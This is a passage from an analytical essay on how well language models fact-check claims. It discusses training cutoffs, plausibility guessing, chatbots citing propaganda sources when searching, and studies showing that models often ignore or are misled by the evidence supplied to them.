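The prompts probably made a difference too. Under ClaimCheck's instructions, a lack of credible support is grounds for "refuted", and "not enough evidence" is a last resort. This suits a dataset where 61% of claims are refuted and only 7% lack evidence. With Braun and colleagues' direct prompt, GPT-4o scored 62.1% without evidence, nine points higher than its score here. Against that score, ClaimCheck's advantage falls to 14 points, which is still substantial.

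Putta and colleagues estimate that ambiguous labels limit any system to about 80% on AVeriTeC. The dataset labels the claim that Joe Biden wants to ban fracking as refuted, but the claim that he said he wants to ban it as having conflicting evidence. A model could know everything Biden said about fracking and still miss one of these labels, so some errors on AVeriTeC are not caused by failures of memory or search.

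### Larger models and newer training data

One objection to the ceiling argument is that developers can raise *k* by building larger models and retraining them more often. This works for old claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and others found that having published fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve models' answers. Many rumours return year after year, so frequent retraining could make a closed-book model quite useful against them.

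Retraining cannot supply facts about events that have not happened yet. Rothermel and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's squared error roughly doubled after its training cutoff. A successor trained on the missing months would have the same problem with later ones. Older facts can settle some new claims, but checking who fired a missile this morning usually requires a source from today.

Suppose half of a newsroom's claims are old rumours, with *k* at 0.9, and half concern current events, with *k* at 0.2. If *r* is 0.95 and *g* is 0.6, overall accuracy is about 79%. Retraining that raised *k* for the old rumours to 0.98 would lift overall accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. Retraining also wouldn't help the model trace photographs whose origin nobody has described in text, for which a fact-checker would use reverse image search.

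### How far plausibility can carry a model

The value of 0.6 for *g* is an assumption, and some results suggest it is too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 81% of the claims from early 2026, half of which were true. If it had the deciding fact for 60% of them, the formula gives *g* = 0.6. If it had the fact for only 20%, *g* would have to be about 0.78. Overall accuracy is not enough to determine which is correct, because better guessing can make up for having fewer of the deciding facts.

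Gemini's errors support only part of the fourth premise. Nearly all of them were rejections of true claims, as one would expect if true news is often surprising. But Gemini accepted very few false claims, which would be odd if disinformation were as plausible as the premise implies. The model may have recognised signs of a hoax, or it may simply have rejected whatever it could not confirm.

A lean towards "false" can also produce a high *g* if most unfamiliar claims are false. Bernardelle and colleagues' models scored 72–83% from memory on Climate-FEVER, and providing evidence added at most eight points. However, the figures for each label imply that just over 70% of the claims share one verdict, so the weakest model did no better than the majority baseline.

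Judging claims by their plausibility probably works best when they repeat familiar themes, as climate myths often do. It helps little with a specific number, date or place, because many alternatives are equally believable.

### When search finds bad sources

When a chatbot lacks a fact, search can supply a false one, even if the chatbot did not learn the falsehood in training. A NewsGuard report gives an example involving a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te. When asked in Mandarin how many people had signed it, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews, part of a network of fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government.

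Web access also coincided with the rise in false answers from 18% to 35% in NewsGuard's earlier tests. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the chatbots declined 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, by which time they were searching the web for current events. But the combined share of false answers and refusals fell from 49% to 35% (NewsGuard, 2025), so the share of accurate answers rose from 51% to 65%.

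With a penalty of 1 for a refusal and 4 for a false answer, as in the squared-error scale, the average penalty still rose from 1.03 to 1.40. The models also changed during the year, so web access may not explain the whole difference.

In July 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested how chatbots with web access handle foreign propaganda. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question that assumed it was true. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude all 30 questions.

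An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the claim or false premise at the start, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three quarters of the time. For instance, Russia had shelled a historic monastery, and when researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all the chatbots that received the question pointed out that its premise was wrong.

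NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. A search engine counted as failing if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often, though Google's did much better than Bing's.

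Bad sources still caused some problems. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. Meta AI accepted a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, and attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Wack's research also suggests that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, as is often the case in the first hours after an event.

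The test has two important limits as evidence that search helps. It included no chatbots without web access, so it cannot show how much search helped. Every narrative was also false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have scored perfectly. The test therefore does not show whether search helps models recognise surprising but true news, which is where closed-book models have the most trouble.

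Forum AI got a less favourable result when it put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four of the same chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This is compatible with NPR's result, because NPR judged only the main point of each answer.

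### When models follow memory instead of evidence

Even sound evidence is useful only if the model uses it. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do so by removing evidence. A model received a claim with a set of sentences, gave a verdict and cited the sentences that supported it. The team then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating the process four times. A model that relied on the evidence should have switched to "not enough information".

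On FEVER, a large set of claims based on Wikipedia, GPT-4o mini lost only 55% of its original accuracy after the first deletion of evidence. Llama 3.1 8B lost 44% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 75%. Some of the remaining sentences may also have supported the claim, in which case keeping the verdict was reasonable. But after four deletions, when little evidence could have been left, GPT-4o mini kept 22% of its original accuracy and Llama kept 32%.

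Ordinary training on fact-checking examples made the problem worse. It raised Llama's accuracy on FEVER from 83% to 96%, but the trained model lost only 11% of that accuracy when the evidence it cited was removed. The team then added examples with the evidence removed, for which the correct answer was "not enough information". Accuracy stayed at 96%, and the model now lost 99% of it after the first deletion. But the added examples lowered accuracy on Climate-FEVER to 75%, from 84% after ordinary training.

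A model that keeps a correct verdict after the evidence is removed does no immediate harm, although its explanation is unreliable. The risk is greater when what a model learned in training conflicts with the evidence. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested seven models several times on each claim without evidence, and treated a model as confident if it always gave the same verdict. They then supplied either sound evidence or a misleading version that GPT-4o had written by changing names or reversing the meaning.

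They also collected 3,995 true claims about events after the models' cutoffs, keeping only those that the models got wrong from memory. The table shows results, in percent, for five of the seven models.

| | Confident error corrected by sound evidence | Confident correct verdict kept despite misleading evidence | Error about a new event corrected by sound evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8 | 71.7 | 57.2 |
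| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.7 | 56.3 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8 | 50.6 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.7 | 40.2 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8 | 30.0 | 97.3 |

Sound evidence corrected fewer than half of each model's confident errors. Llama 3 8B accepted almost all the evidence about new events, but it also abandoned most of its correct verdicts when the evidence was misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at resisting misleading evidence, but it still rejected almost three quarters of the true claims about new events even when given a source that confirmed them. Relying on sources is safe only when the sources are good, but a model that relies on its training knowledge instead cannot learn what happened after its cutoff.

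Larger models may handle this conflict better. Within the Llama 3 family, good evidence was much more likely to correct the 70-billion-parameter model than bad evidence was to mislead it, while the reverse was true of the 8-billion-parameter model. Newer models have since replaced all those in this test and may respond differently to good and bad evidence.

The formula shows how much this matters for search. The model that holds the deciding fact for 20% of claims has an accuracy of 67% without search. Suppose search always finds sound evidence for the other 80%, and the evidence never changes a correct guess. If the model corrects 26% of its wrong guesses, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on new events, its overall accuracy rises to 75%. If it corrects 97%, as Llama 3 8B did, its accuracy rises to 98%. Reliance on memory can therefore remove most of the benefit of search, though under these favourable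 assumptions even a model that rarely corrects its guesses gains some accuracy.

Search can become even less helpful when it returns a lot of text. Bernardelle and colleagues placed the correct evidence at different points in an unrelated article about llamas and varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy generally fell as the text grew longer, and it was lowest when the evidence was somewhere in the middle. On FEVEROUS, Qwen2.5-7B scored 82% with the evidence alone but 52% with the evidence in the middle of the longest text, ten points below its closed-book score. Qwen3-32B was much steadier, scoring at least 76% when the evidence was in the middle.
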